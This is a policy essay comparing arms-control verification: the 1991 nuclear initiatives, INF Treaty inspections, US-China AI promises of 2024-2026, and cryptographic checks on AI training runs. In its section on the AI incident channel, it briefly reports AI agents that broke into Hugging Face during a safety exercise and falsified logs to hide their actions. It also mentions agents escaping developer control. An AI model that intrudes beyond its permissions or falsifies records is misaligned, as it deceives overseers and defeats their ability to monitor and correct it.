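Negotiators on chemical weapons waited for verification and got it, but negotiators on biological weapons might never have got it, because biological production is easier to hide. An army needs tonnes of nerve agent to change the course of a battle, and making it takes particular ingredients that inspectors can count. A biological programme can grow its weapon from a small sample, then wash out the tanks and go back to making vaccines.

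### The nuclear withdrawals of 1991

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced large cuts in tactical nuclear weapons, the shorter-range weapons meant for use on or near a battlefield. He promised to eliminate all the ground-launched ones and to take nuclear weapons off surface ships and attack submarines. Some of the naval warheads would be stored and the rest dismantled. He also promised to cut the stock of nuclear bombs for aircraft by about two-thirds. Gorbachev made largely matching promises eight days later, and Yeltsin renewed them after the Soviet Union collapsed. None of these promises was legally binding, and neither country had a right to inspect the other's warheads.

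Sokov and Potter, in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992* (2018), estimate that the promises removed at least 25,000 tactical nuclear weapons, a deeper cut than any treaty had achieved. An unofficial estimate puts the Soviet stock in 1991 at almost 22,000. By the early 2000s Russia had perhaps 5,000, of which about 2,000 were ready for use. The United States finished its reductions in 2003, and Russia probably finished about four years later.

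The lack of agreed definitions soon caused trouble. Both countries had promised to put some naval weapons in "central storage". The Americans took this to mean places far from the bases where ships and aircraft operated, while the Russians took it to mean any store run by the defence ministry's nuclear weapons department, including stores at naval bases. A Russian general said in 2007 that the navy could put the weapons back on its ships if necessary.

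Nobody had agreed on starting numbers either. Russia says it has cut its tactical weapons by 75 per cent, but has never said from what total. It would have 5,500 left if it started with 22,000, and 3,750 if it started with 15,000. NATO and Russia briefly exchanged percentages, but the Kosovo war of 1999 ended this.

In 2004 Russia said it no longer considered itself bound by the initiatives, and called its promises a goodwill gesture. It kept reducing anyway, and in 2018 said the initiatives were still fully relevant. The Washington Times (2020) reported an official American finding that Russia was not keeping all its promises, particularly the one to eliminate warheads for its ground forces. A later American report found Russia in compliance, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns*. Without inspections, an outsider can't easily tell whether Russian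 conduct changed or only the American assessment of it. New Russian missiles that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads make this even harder. In 2023 Russia announced that it was sending tactical nuclear weapons to Belarus, from which it had withdrawn them three decades earlier.

### When restraint holds without inspection

The most important condition in 1991 was that both governments wanted to remove most of these weapons whatever the other did. The Soviet Union was falling apart, and its leaders feared losing control of warheads in the Caucasus and Central Asia, where an armed Azerbaijani movement had tried to seize some. The United States shared this fear and had little use left for battlefield nuclear weapons. Its Joint Chiefs of Staff proposed deeper naval cuts than Bush accepted. Restraint is easier in this situation than in an assurance game, where each side wants to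 restrain itself only if the other does.

This also makes the deal's effect hard to measure, since both countries might have scrapped many of the weapons without it. Its clearest contribution was speed. Sokov and Potter describe a trade-off between speed and durability. Speed mattered more in 1991 because the Soviet Union was breaking up and a treaty might have taken years to negotiate. Bush's announcement also gave Gorbachev an American concession to show his generals.

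Neither country risked much if the other cheated. Each kept thousands of long-range nuclear weapons. Two months earlier, they had signed a treaty to reduce those weapons, with inspections. A few thousand hidden tactical warheads would not have given Russia a decisive advantage. Nuclear deterrence gave the United States similar protection in 1972, which is one reason the huge Soviet violation did not lead to disaster.

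Both countries could also go back on their promises if circumstances changed. The United States kept some warheads for naval cruise missiles in storage and did not decide to retire them until 2010. Because the promises could be reversed, each country took less risk in making them but was also less reassured by the other's.

The method has not worked as well since. In 2001 President George W. Bush proposed large cuts in long-range weapons without a formal agreement, but Vladimir Putin insisted on a treaty, though he settled for a very short one. In 2013 President Obama proposed lowering the limits on long-range warheads by about a third through a joint declaration. By then Russia wanted something in return for its restraint, and it refused to go lower unless the two countries also dealt with missile defence and long-range conventional weapons.

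Gorbachev had offered to turn the promises of 1991 into a verifiable treaty. The United States wasn't ready to negotiate one, and the Soviet Union dissolved within three months. A treaty could at least have set the starting numbers and defined central storage while both governments were willing.

A government relying on an unverified promise, whether about biological weapons, warheads or AI, has to judge what the other government would do if nobody were checking. In 1991 the Americans had good evidence for their judgement, because they could see the Soviet state losing control of its own territory. In 1972 they knew why they had given up biological weapons themselves, but they knew very little about whether Soviet leaders saw those weapons the same way.

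## The INF Treaty: inspection accepted, then a treaty lost

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987, four years before they exchanged unverified promises about battlefield weapons. The treaty banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and it was the most closely inspected nuclear arms treaty up to that time. Soviet governments had refused much weaker inspections for decades, so people who believe that better verification makes new agreements possible often cite this treaty.

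The treaty settled a dispute over missiles in Europe. In the 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach targets throughout Western Europe. In 1979 NATO decided to install 572 American missiles in response, starting in 1983, and to offer talks in the meantime. According to the U.S. State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)*, President Reagan proposed in 1981 that both sides give up such missiles altogether. Soviet negotiators refused, walked out in November 1983 and did not return until March 1985.

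### Why a ban was easier to check

At Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev agreed that each country could keep enough intermediate-range missiles to carry 100 warheads, as long as none were in Europe. For the Soviet Union that meant 33 SS-20s. An American satellite photograph of an SS-20 in Siberia would then not have proved a violation, because the missile might have been one of the 33. The legal missiles would also have needed crews, depots and practice launches, any of which could have served a few illegal missiles as well.

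In July 1987 Gorbachev accepted a worldwide ban instead. Once both countries had destroyed their missiles, a single confirmed sighting of one would prove a violation. The treaty also prohibited production and flight tests, so a government that hid some missiles could not have test-fired them to see whether they still worked.

As Coe and Vaynman's theory predicts, a ban also makes a few hidden weapons matter more. But both countries kept long-range warheads that could hit the same targets, so a secret stock of SS-20s would have given the Soviet Union little military advantage.

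### How the inspections worked

When the two governments signed the treaty, they exchanged lists of their missiles, launchers and sites, with technical descriptions, and agreed to update these every six months. From 1 July 1988, each had 60 days to check the other's list in person. *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (Harahan, 2019), the official history of the American inspection agency, describes ten-person teams visiting sites from California to eastern Siberia. Some sites were in allied countries such as Britain and East Germany.

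Inspectors then watched the missiles being destroyed. General Roland Lajoie, the agency's first director, led the team that witnessed the first Soviet elimination, at the Kapustin Yar test range. Lajoie says in *The INF Treaty* that the Soviet hosts had opened both ends of the missile's canister so that the Americans could take measurements and confirm that the missile was an SS-20. Other teams visited bases that had closed.

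Each side could also make short-notice visits to any site on the list, including those that had closed. It was allowed 20 visits a year for the first three years, 15 for the next five and 10 for the last five, or 185 in all. According to a Soviet account reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, the inspectors named the site only after landing at an agreed airport. Their hosts then had nine hours to get them there, and they could stay for up to 24 hours. If the Americans had chosen at random among some 130 sites, each site would have had about a 15 per cent chance of a visit in each of the first three years. They could improve on random choice by using intelligence to select sites.

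The remaining worry was new production. A factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, had assembled the SS-20 and still made permitted missiles with a similar-looking stage, so the treaty let the Americans monitor it. Up to 30 American inspectors watched its gates around the clock. Soviet inspectors did the same at a former rocket motor plant in Magna, Utah.

The U.S. State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001) gives the totals for the thirteen years of inspections:

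| | United States | Soviet Union and successor states |
|---|---|---|
| Sites declared | 31 | 133 |
| Missiles destroyed | 846 | 1,846 |
| Launchers destroyed | 289 | 825 |
| Inspections carried out | 851 | 540 |

Each kind of check made up for a weakness in another, which is also how Harack and colleagues would combine imperfect checks on AI. Counting missiles as they were destroyed would have meant little without a starting number, and that number would soon have been out of date if the factory had kept producing missiles. But inspectors could visit only the sites on the list, and the CIA's deputy director admitted in the *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* that the Soviet Union might still hide a missile somewhere on its territory.

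In March 1987 the Americans proposed inspections at "any time and place", and Moscow surprised them by accepting, according to documents published by the National Security Archive (2019). In April Gorbachev offered the American secretary of state, George Shultz, a more extensive inspection system than the United States was prepared to accept. The final treaty allowed each country to inspect only listed sites.

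### New methods or a new leader

Harack and colleagues cite the INF Treaty as a case where new verification methods widened what governments could agree to. The rival explanation is that the Soviet government changed its mind under Gorbachev, which made fairly ordinary methods usable. If new methods were decisive, a technical advance should have come shortly before Soviet leaders agreed to inspection. If Gorbachev was decisive, he should have accepted methods that earlier Soviet leaders could also have accepted.

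The second pattern fits better. Harahan notes that the United States had been proposing on-site inspection for more than 30 years. The first real Soviet concession came at a conference on European security in Stockholm, where 35 countries were negotiating confidence-building measures such as advance notice of military exercises. Kosaka, in *Overcoming the Second Cold War*, writes that the Soviet Union and its allies had wanted vague terms for the conference to avoid strict verification. The talks opened in January 1984 and made little progress for more than two years.

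Hotta (2021), who studied Soviet diplomacy at the conference, credits the change to Gorbachev, to a foreign minister with no diplomatic experience, and to the Soviet negotiator in Stockholm. At the end of August 1986, the chief of the Soviet general staff came in person to announce that his country would accept inspection of its territory (Los Angeles Times, *Tough Security Issues Remain, but Optimism Marks Last Days of Stockholm Talks*). His presence mattered because soldiers were among the main opponents of inspection. Lundin recalls that the military resisted it in several countries, "not only in Moscow".

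The Stockholm inspections required no new technology, so a Soviet government could have agreed to them in the 1950s. A team of four officers could visit a large military exercise, and the host had no right to refuse. The agreement limited the number of inspections, and only five took place in 1987.

Within about two years of the Stockholm agreement, Gorbachev also gave way on inspectors at missile bases, short-notice inspections in the chemical weapons talks, and American technicians at the Soviet nuclear test site. Checking a missile canister has little in common with measuring an underground explosion, so the methods for all of these are unlikely to have matured at the same time.

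Soviet records support the same conclusion. In February 1987 the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, stopped insisting that a deal on intermediate-range missiles wait for deals on long-range missiles and missile defence. The day before, Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev had argued for this step on political grounds in a memo. He thought Reagan, weakened by scandal, would agree to nothing in his last two years without a major Soviet initiative. He also wanted to offset the bad impression that renewed Soviet nuclear tests would make in Europe.

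Much of the capacity to inspect came after the agreement. Reagan ordered the creation of the American inspection agency on 15 January 1988, five weeks after he signed the treaty. It started with about 40 officers in temporary offices and held practice inspections that spring. Its first teams reached Soviet bases in July. The two governments were still working out detailed procedures years later, and had amended them 16 times by 2001.

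Harack and colleagues' explanation still has some merit. In a statement held by the Reagan Library (1986), Reagan welcomed the Stockholm agreement but said that a treaty reducing forces would need very different inspections. Watching an exercise does not reveal how many missiles a country owns. NATO had insisted from the start that any deal be verifiable, and the United States had outlined a comprehensive inspection system in February 1986, a year before the Politburo's decision. The negotiators therefore had a detailed plan to argue over, and they finished the treaty nine months after the Americans presented their draft. Without that work they might have taken much longer, and Reagan had only a year left in office when he signed.

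The Soviet Union also had a good reason to want the deal. The American missiles in Europe could reach Soviet territory within minutes, and the National Security Archive attributes the Soviet military's support for the treaty to its fear of them. Gorbachev was open to inspection, but he might have had more trouble persuading his generals if the United States had had no missiles to remove.

The INF Treaty is therefore weak evidence that inventing a better verification method will persuade an unwilling government to negotiate, and stronger evidence for having a method ready in case that government changes its mind.

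Some sceptics say that arms control succeeds only when the parties no longer need it. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research group critical of most arms control, quotes the strategist Colin Gray: "As peace breaks out, can arms control be far behind?" Relations were improving by 1987, and Jack Matlock, then the American ambassador in Moscow, saw the new Soviet position on inspection as a symbol of the growing trust that made the treaty possible. But the two sides' armies still faced each other across a divided Germany, and the treaty removed missiles that each side had reason to fear.

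### A missile that Russia said was legal

The inspections ended on schedule on 31 May 2001, although the ban had no end date. The Russian foreign ministry praised the treaty as "unprecedented valuable experience", according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *INF Treaty Inspection Regime Successfully Concluded* (2001). After that, each government had to rely on its own intelligence to check the other, though either could still raise a complaint in the treaty's joint commission. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2012) reported that the main parties were still, in 2012, exchanging the notifications the treaty required.

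In 2014 the United States declared that Russia was violating the treaty, and it repeated the charge in each of the next three years. Russia Matters reports that American officials accused Russia of developing, testing and deploying a cruise missile with a prohibited range, which they called the SSC-8. Russia denied the accusation and said the missile flew less than 500 kilometres.

The two countries had a similar argument in 1987. The Soviet side said its new SS-23 missile had a range of only 400 kilometres, which would have put it outside the treaty, but the Americans wanted it included. Gorbachev gave way and had all 239 of the missiles destroyed, which angered his own officers but meant that nobody had to prove the missile's range. Russia made no such concession in the later dispute, so the disagreement about range became one about whether Russia was cheating.

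Continued inspections might not have caught the SSC-8. The short-notice visits covered sites listed because of older missiles, and the monitors at Votkinsk were watching for ballistic missiles. A new cruise missile built and stored elsewhere could have escaped both. In any case, American intelligence believed it had found the missile without inspectors. Joint measurements of the missile might have helped convince other governments, but Russia would have had to agree to them. Even good evidence has to be interpreted, and SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, had warned in 1985 that governments can't separate interpretation from the political atmosphere.

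### After detection

Fred Iklé, a strategist at RAND who later headed the American arms control agency, foresaw this problem before the superpowers had signed any major arms treaty. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, Iklé (1960) argued that the risk of being caught deters a government only if it expects the consequences to outweigh its gains. He developed the argument in a 1961 article, "After Detection—What?", warning that detection, which the arms control debate heavily stressed, was not enough. He also wanted governments to study how a violator might "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

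Iklé expected little from world opinion, because the public has a short memory. He thought economic sanctions would restrain cautious governments more than reckless ones, and that the injured country might not want to endanger other policies over a violation it could no longer prevent. He divided military responses into two kinds. A restorative response puts the injured country back where it would have been without the agreement, for example by letting it resume the programme it had given up. A punitive response leaves the violator worse off than before it cheated.

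A restorative response is a poor deterrent. If the violator escapes detection, it gains an advantage, and if it is caught, it ends up roughly where it would have been with no treaty. Iklé summed up the cheater's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". To deter cheating more effectively, a country has to convince a potential violator in advance that it would respond by spending more on defence than it otherwise would and accepting the dangers of a faster arms race.

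Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, checked these predictions against forty years of experience. Governments had set up many more bodies to handle complaints and had learned to aim sanctions more precisely. But Roberts found few cases in which a serious violator had returned to compliance without a change of regime. He also noticed that governments seldom help to punish a violation that doesn't threaten them, and that they can find it more convenient to dispute the evidence than to act on it.

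The National Institute for Public Policy blames Washington, which it says is usually reluctant to act on violations for fear of damaging the agreement. In the INF case, the United States publicly accused Russia of a violation in 2014 but did not announce that it would withdraw until October 2018. The treaty ended on 2 August 2019.

Withdrawal was a restorative response in Iklé's sense, because it freed the United States to build the kind of missile it accused Russia of already having. However likely detection is, the threat to end a treaty deters only a government that would rather keep it, and Russia may no longer have wanted to keep this one. Russia Matters links the new missile to Russian worries about new military technologies and the shift in Europe's balance of power towards NATO since the Cold War. If those worries had made Russia want intermediate-range missiles again, the end of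 the treaty removed the legal obstacle to having them.

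## American and Chinese understandings on AI, 2024 to 2026

The United States and China have made several promises to each other about AI since 2024. None of them limits what either country may develop or provides for inspections. President Biden and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, made the first, on AI and nuclear weapons, in November 2024. President Trump met Xi three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, at the White House in September and in Shenzhen in November. The later promises came out of the second and third of these meetings.

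American officials now call AI "super intelligence", or SI, Trump's preferred term. They mean AI in general, including today's systems, and not only hypothetical machines far more capable than people. The White House announced in September that both countries had agreed to use the term (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but Chinese officials have kept saying "artificial intelligence".

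| Promise | Example of a violation | What the other side could see |
|---|---|---|
| Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons (2024) | Software that can launch missiles without a human order | Almost nothing before a launch |
| Continued dialogue on AI (September 2026) | Refusing to meet | Everything |
| Warnings about serious AI incidents (September 2026) | Silence about an AI system that has escaped its developer's control | Damage on its own territory, but not an incident inside a foreign company |
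| Humans take part in major military decisions (November 2026, by the American account) | An attack that software starts by itself | The attack, but not who or what ordered it |

### Nuclear weapons

In 2024 the American and Chinese governments affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Satellites that can count missile silos can't show how a government would decide to fire the missiles. An inspector who could check that would also learn how the country's nuclear command works, and perhaps how to disable it. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the transparency needed to verify this commitment far exceeds what either country's security would allow.

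The pledge may hold anyway, because neither leader has much to gain from a machine that could start a nuclear war without him. Like the withdrawals of 1991, it probably commits both governments to something they wanted to do. Either government would be more tempted to break the pledge if it came to fear an attack too fast for its leaders to respond.

A government could also keep this promise to the letter and still go to war because of AI. War on the Rocks (2026), an American online magazine on military affairs, describes how an early-warning system might report an attack that isn't happening, or software that advises commanders might favour escalation. Researchers have found that some language models, including one from the Chinese company DeepSeek, tend to recommend nuclear options in simulated crises. According to the same article, a false intelligence report generated by AI nearly "started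 a war" between the United States and China in the spring of 2026, during American operations against Iran. If a president had ordered an attack because of such a report, the promise would still have been kept, since a human would have made the decision.

### The dialogue and the incident channel

In CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, a Chinese commerce ministry spokesman said that Vice Premier He Lifeng and the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had held a first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism. The two men were also negotiating tariffs, so a trade dispute could easily interrupt their talks on AI. A Taiwanese report, UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, gave 27 November as the date of the next session. Public reports do not make clear whether that session took place.

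Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would not oblige anyone to use the methods. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese business outlet Caixin, Gilad Abiri proposed that the governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system, which would at least give the governments a rule to check.

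The incident channel is a more definite promise, but in mid-November it still wasn't working. Officials had mostly relied on direct contact between senior people, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA (2026). The governments had not explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). They also had not published a threshold for sending one. Until they agree on a threshold, neither can accuse the other of breaking the promise by not sending an alert.

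Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger was an AI agent, a system that acts on its own over many steps, breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told VOA he expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models had already broken into Hugging Face, an AI platform, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to conceal their actions. Such concealment may delay when a developer learns of an incident, and further delay when its government does.

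Chan's colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents and unexpected behaviour from deliberate attacks using AI. The channel is much better suited to accidents, since a government won't tell its rival that it is attacking. But the country that suffers the damage may be unable to tell whether it was deliberate. An attacker could falsely claim to have lost control of an agent, so a government that really had lost control might have to hand over logs or let in foreign investigators to be believed. That would bring back the problem of secrecy. Triolo thought the channel's survival would depend on how the two sides protected sensitive information.

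Early in December, The Times of Israel's *Chinese-linked hackers said to be behind recent security breaches* (2026) relayed a New York Times report, citing American officials, that hackers tied to China had probably used an advanced AI tool to break into several American government networks, including sensitive CIA and FBI systems. An incident channel would not have given warning of a deliberate operation like this.

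### What companies would have to tell their governments

Governments can share only what they know, and private companies run most of the systems that might cause an incident. Lee and Hedlin argue in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that neither American nor Chinese companies currently supply the information the channel would need.

No American federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. Some states have passed reporting laws, but the federal bills have stalled in Congress. Leading companies have signed an accord with the White House promising to find and fix safety problems. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they agreed on 3 December to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to announce controls meant to stop models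 from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Neither the accord nor these steps oblige a company to report an incident to the government, though the steps may help it notice one. A White House task force is designing a government reporting system, but it can't impose one itself.

The federal centre that tests AI models is also short of money. Its budget is $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. Lee and Hedlin note that American developers released 59 notable models in 2025, while British developers released one.

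The Chinese government has more power over its companies, but the expertise is scattered. Its internet regulator has recently required safety tests and safeguards against loss of control. But several ministries share supervision, and some lack technical staff. Many of the best specialists work at private institutes that can't demand access to a company's most advanced models or internal records. Lee and Hedlin see a possible template in a framework from Z.ai, a Chinese developer, and Concordia, a safety organisation. It sorts models into green (safe to publish in full), yellow (staged or restricted release) and red (no release until reviewed).

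Both countries would need much the same systems for a treaty as for overseeing their own AI companies. A government that can't get those companies to report incidents promptly could hardly vouch to a rival for every large training run on its territory.

### Humans in military decisions

Bessent announced the military understanding on American television on 20 November, the day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of it from him, one that humans should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and the other that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". These promises are very different, because a general may approve an operation once and his forces may then choose thousands of targets. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat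 algoritmus*, a Czech report, asked whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the whole operation.

VOA did not find the agreement in any written statement released after the talks. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account, reports that Xi called for both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, but it does not mention military use. Xi may well have agreed to what Bessent described, but if the two governments later disagree about what they promised, they will have no common text to consult.

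According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance. If American forces recovered a Chinese drone whose software could choose its own targets, the wreckage wouldn't prove a violation, because the drone could also be set to wait for an operator's approval. The Chinese military would hold the records of who approved the attack and could alter them before showing them to anyone.

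Commanders also have more reason to break this promise than the nuclear one. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its enemies. Waiting for a person to decide takes time, so an officer who suspects that the enemy has stopped waiting has a reason to stop too, even if he would have preferred both sides to keep people in charge. Liao expects commanders under wartime pressure to rely on machine recommendations unless someone first defines which decisions humans must make.

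On 20 November Trump also announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported no details of their content or when the two governments would negotiate them, so there is not yet a specific commitment to verify.

### Hotlines and their history

The article in War on the Rocks treats the dialogue and the incident channel as confidence-building measures, not as arms control. By that standard, the lack of inspections is not a major flaw. After the Cuban Missile Crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, and American officials used it during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. In 1987 the two countries added permanent centres for exchanging information about nuclear risks. The centres began handling cyber incidents in 2013, and in October 2016 President Obama used the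 line to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election.

These arrangements worked without inspectors because each side could judge whether the other was using them. The 1972 agreement on incidents at sea worked the same way, since a captain can see when a foreign warship comes too close. An AI incident may begin inside a company's data centre, where the other government cannot see it. The channel therefore depends more on honesty than the naval agreement did, at least until the damage crosses a border.

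Confidence-building measures are also easy to abandon. In 2023, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia announced that it would stop sharing the information about its armed forces that European states exchange under the Vienna Document. According to War on the Rocks, such measures still have some value after they fail, because a country that stops behaving as expected gives the others an early warning.

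Some fear that weak promises will replace stronger ones. Negotiating small measures can become an end in itself, and leaders can present them at home as proof that they have dealt with the danger. Bessent called the military understanding one of the main achievements of Trump's trip. In the past, stronger measures have sometimes followed weak ones. Much stricter inspections came soon after the Stockholm agreement of 1986, though none came after the data exchanges under the Biological Weapons Convention.

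So far the promises on AI have not displaced anything stronger, because Washington and Beijing were not negotiating a limit. Chris McGuire, who worked on the US National Security Council, thought the September results might be close to the most that relations between the two countries allowed. The military promise is the most likely to displace something stronger, because it sounds like a rule and could discourage officials from working out what it should mean.

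### Would either government accept a limit?

Vance's 2025 remark is still the best American evidence that a lack of verification is an obstacle to agreement. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse quote him as unsure whether China would join an American pause, a doubt that good verification could settle.

Trump has a different objection. In September he played down calls for a slowdown and argued that "whoever wins AI, wins". He repeated the line on the day he announced joint guardrails, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). At the Shenzhen summit he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". The United States had tightened its export controls on AI chips three days earlier. Bessent called the lead of American laboratories the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. A leader who thinks the winner takes everything,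 and who expects to win, may prefer the race to any limit, even one that inspectors could check well.

A lead over China might in principle make Washington more willing to slow down. Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, has argued that democracies need as large a lead as possible so that they have room to slow. But in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, found that nobody she asked in Washington could say clearly how large a lead would be enough. Tests have consistently put Chinese models months behind American ones, yet Americans keep worrying that China is catching up or has some hidden advantage. Qian considers this largely a psychological problem. Verification could help with one part of it, the fear of a secret Chinese project, but it would not calm people who treat Chinese ambitions or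 resources as achievements.

Chinese officials reject the idea of a race more readily than Trump does, but they haven't endorsed a slowdown. Beijing News' *全球人工智能竞赛进入“中美争霸”？* (2026) reports that in June the foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said AI was not reserved for great powers and should not slide into confrontation. In September, after Amodei called for slower development, her colleague Guo Jiakun condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*, drawing on Bloomberg, reports that senior people in China's AI industry have generally not called for a slowdown either, and that the government treats AI as a source of economic growth and national power.

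However, Guo's answer is weaker evidence than it looks. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) reports that Amodei had combined his appeal for a global slowdown with a call to keep advanced chips from China. The state-run Global Times dismissed his essay as an attempt to hold China back. A Chinese government could object to the combination and still consider a limit that applied equally to both countries. The American offer on multiple-warhead missiles in 1970 was similarly one-sided.

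Beijing wants some rules. Asked on 28 September whether the new dialogue meant that China was adopting the narrower American approach, Guo replied that the United Nations should remain the main channel for governing AI, according to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026). Chinese officials have also visited the country's laboratories to discuss restricting the release of the most advanced models. A company that holds back a release can still train its next model, so we can infer little from these visits about whether China would accept a limit on development. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade scholar quoted by Global Times, thinks the United States wants to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. Few Chinese leaders would find that bargain attractive, even if they could verify it well.

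For now, a lack of political will explains the absence of an American-Chinese limit on AI development better than the difficulty of verifying one does. In their public accounts of the 2026 meetings, neither government proposes a limit or names the inspections that would make one acceptable. If verification were the main obstacle, they would probably be arguing about it, as Kennedy and Khrushchev argued about inspections for a test ban. Chinese and Western researchers published a joint paper on verification in November, but their governments have not taken up the question in public.

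The two explanations are hard to separate completely. A government that believes nobody could verify a limit has little reason to propose one, and its officials may talk about winning because they see no alternative. Better verification tools would test this, because a government that had been using verification as an excuse would have to give a different reason for not agreeing to limits.

Political will can also change quickly. In September Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, and two months later he announced joint guardrails with China. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Florida, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia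 saga*.

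## Checking what runs in AI data centres

If the United States and China decided to limit AI development, they could check some promises straight away. Inspectors could count the chips in a declared data centre, as they once counted missiles, but they could not yet confirm what the chips were computing. Most proposed limits on AI depend on knowing that. Governments mostly rely on what companies tell them. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that recent European, American and Chinese rules require developers to report on their own systems, which cannot replace checks by outsiders.

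### What states could check in 2025

Harack and colleagues made four pessimistic assumptions so that their conclusions would hold even if technology and politics made verification harder. They assumed that developers could spread training over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, so inspectors would have to cover small sites as well as large ones. They also assumed that better algorithms might sharply increase what a given number of chips can do, that armies and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might have to regulate even that work in detail.

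They then rated how well states could verify several kinds of agreement:

| Agreement | In 2025 | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Share AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to emergencies in computer systems | No | Maybe |
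| Regulate computations in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Sharing has political limits because a state that gives away chips or knowledge can't be sure how the receiver will use them later, so it must accept some misuse. A joint project is easier to check because its members can see what happens to their contributions. European states accepted such an arrangement for vital industries in the European Coal and Steel Community. AI weapons are the hardest to check because they move around and armies have strong reasons to hide how the weapons work. The understanding that Trump and Xi reached in November about the role of humans in military decisions is hard to check for the same reasons.

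These ratings are expert judgements, and they depend heavily on the assumption of "serious effort". Harack and colleagues expect AI computations to remain largely unverifiable unless governments find the political will to build and install the equipment.

Rules about computation are difficult to check because even detailed power readings from inside a data centre don't yet reliably show what kind of work the chips are doing. A verifier therefore needs a way to check the data and code, which the prover most wants to hide.

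### Following one training run

Suppose two states agree on two rules. No training run may use more than 20 million chip-hours (one chip working for one hour), and nobody may train a model on instructions for making biological weapons. A company in one of the states plans to train a model on 10,000 chips for 60 days, or 14.4 million chip-hours. The company is the prover, and the other state is the verifier. The numbers are invented, but the procedure follows Harack and colleagues, who built on work by Yonadav Shavit.

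The procedure relies on cryptographic commitments. A commitment is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. The code doesn't reveal what is in the file, but changing a single character of the file would produce a different code. If the company hands over the code today and the file next month, recalculating the code will show whether the company altered the file in between.

Before training starts, inspectors from both states examine the data centre's hardware and wiring. They install seals and sensors that would reveal tampering, and they return when the company replaces broken equipment. The company then commits to its training plan, which includes the data, the algorithms and the model's starting weights. Without a check on the starting weights, a company could present a half-trained model as a new one and leave out the chip-hours it had already used. The company therefore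 has to generate the starting weights from a source of random numbers that the verifier can check.

During training, the hardware regularly saves a snapshot of the weights and sends the verifier a commitment to each one. The company keeps the snapshots themselves.

The checks take place in a neutral data centre, perhaps in a third country. Both states inspect and guard it, and nothing goes in or out unless both agree. After training, the verifier picks some of the intervals between snapshots at random, and the company sends the files for those intervals, encrypted. Computers in the neutral data centre recalculate the commitments to check that the files are genuine, then repeat the training from one snapshot to see whether it produces the next. They also search the training data for forbidden material, using tests that the verifier keeps secret so that the company can't prepare for them. Both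 states learn whether the run passed, and the neutral data centre deletes the company's files.

The verifier must choose which intervals to check only after the company has committed to all of them, or the company could falsify the ones it knew would not be checked. *OVIG* (2026), a proposal for checking training through a blockchain, uses the same order. But it works only if most members of the checking committee are honest, and it doesn't keep data private during a dispute, so it would not be enough for two rival states.

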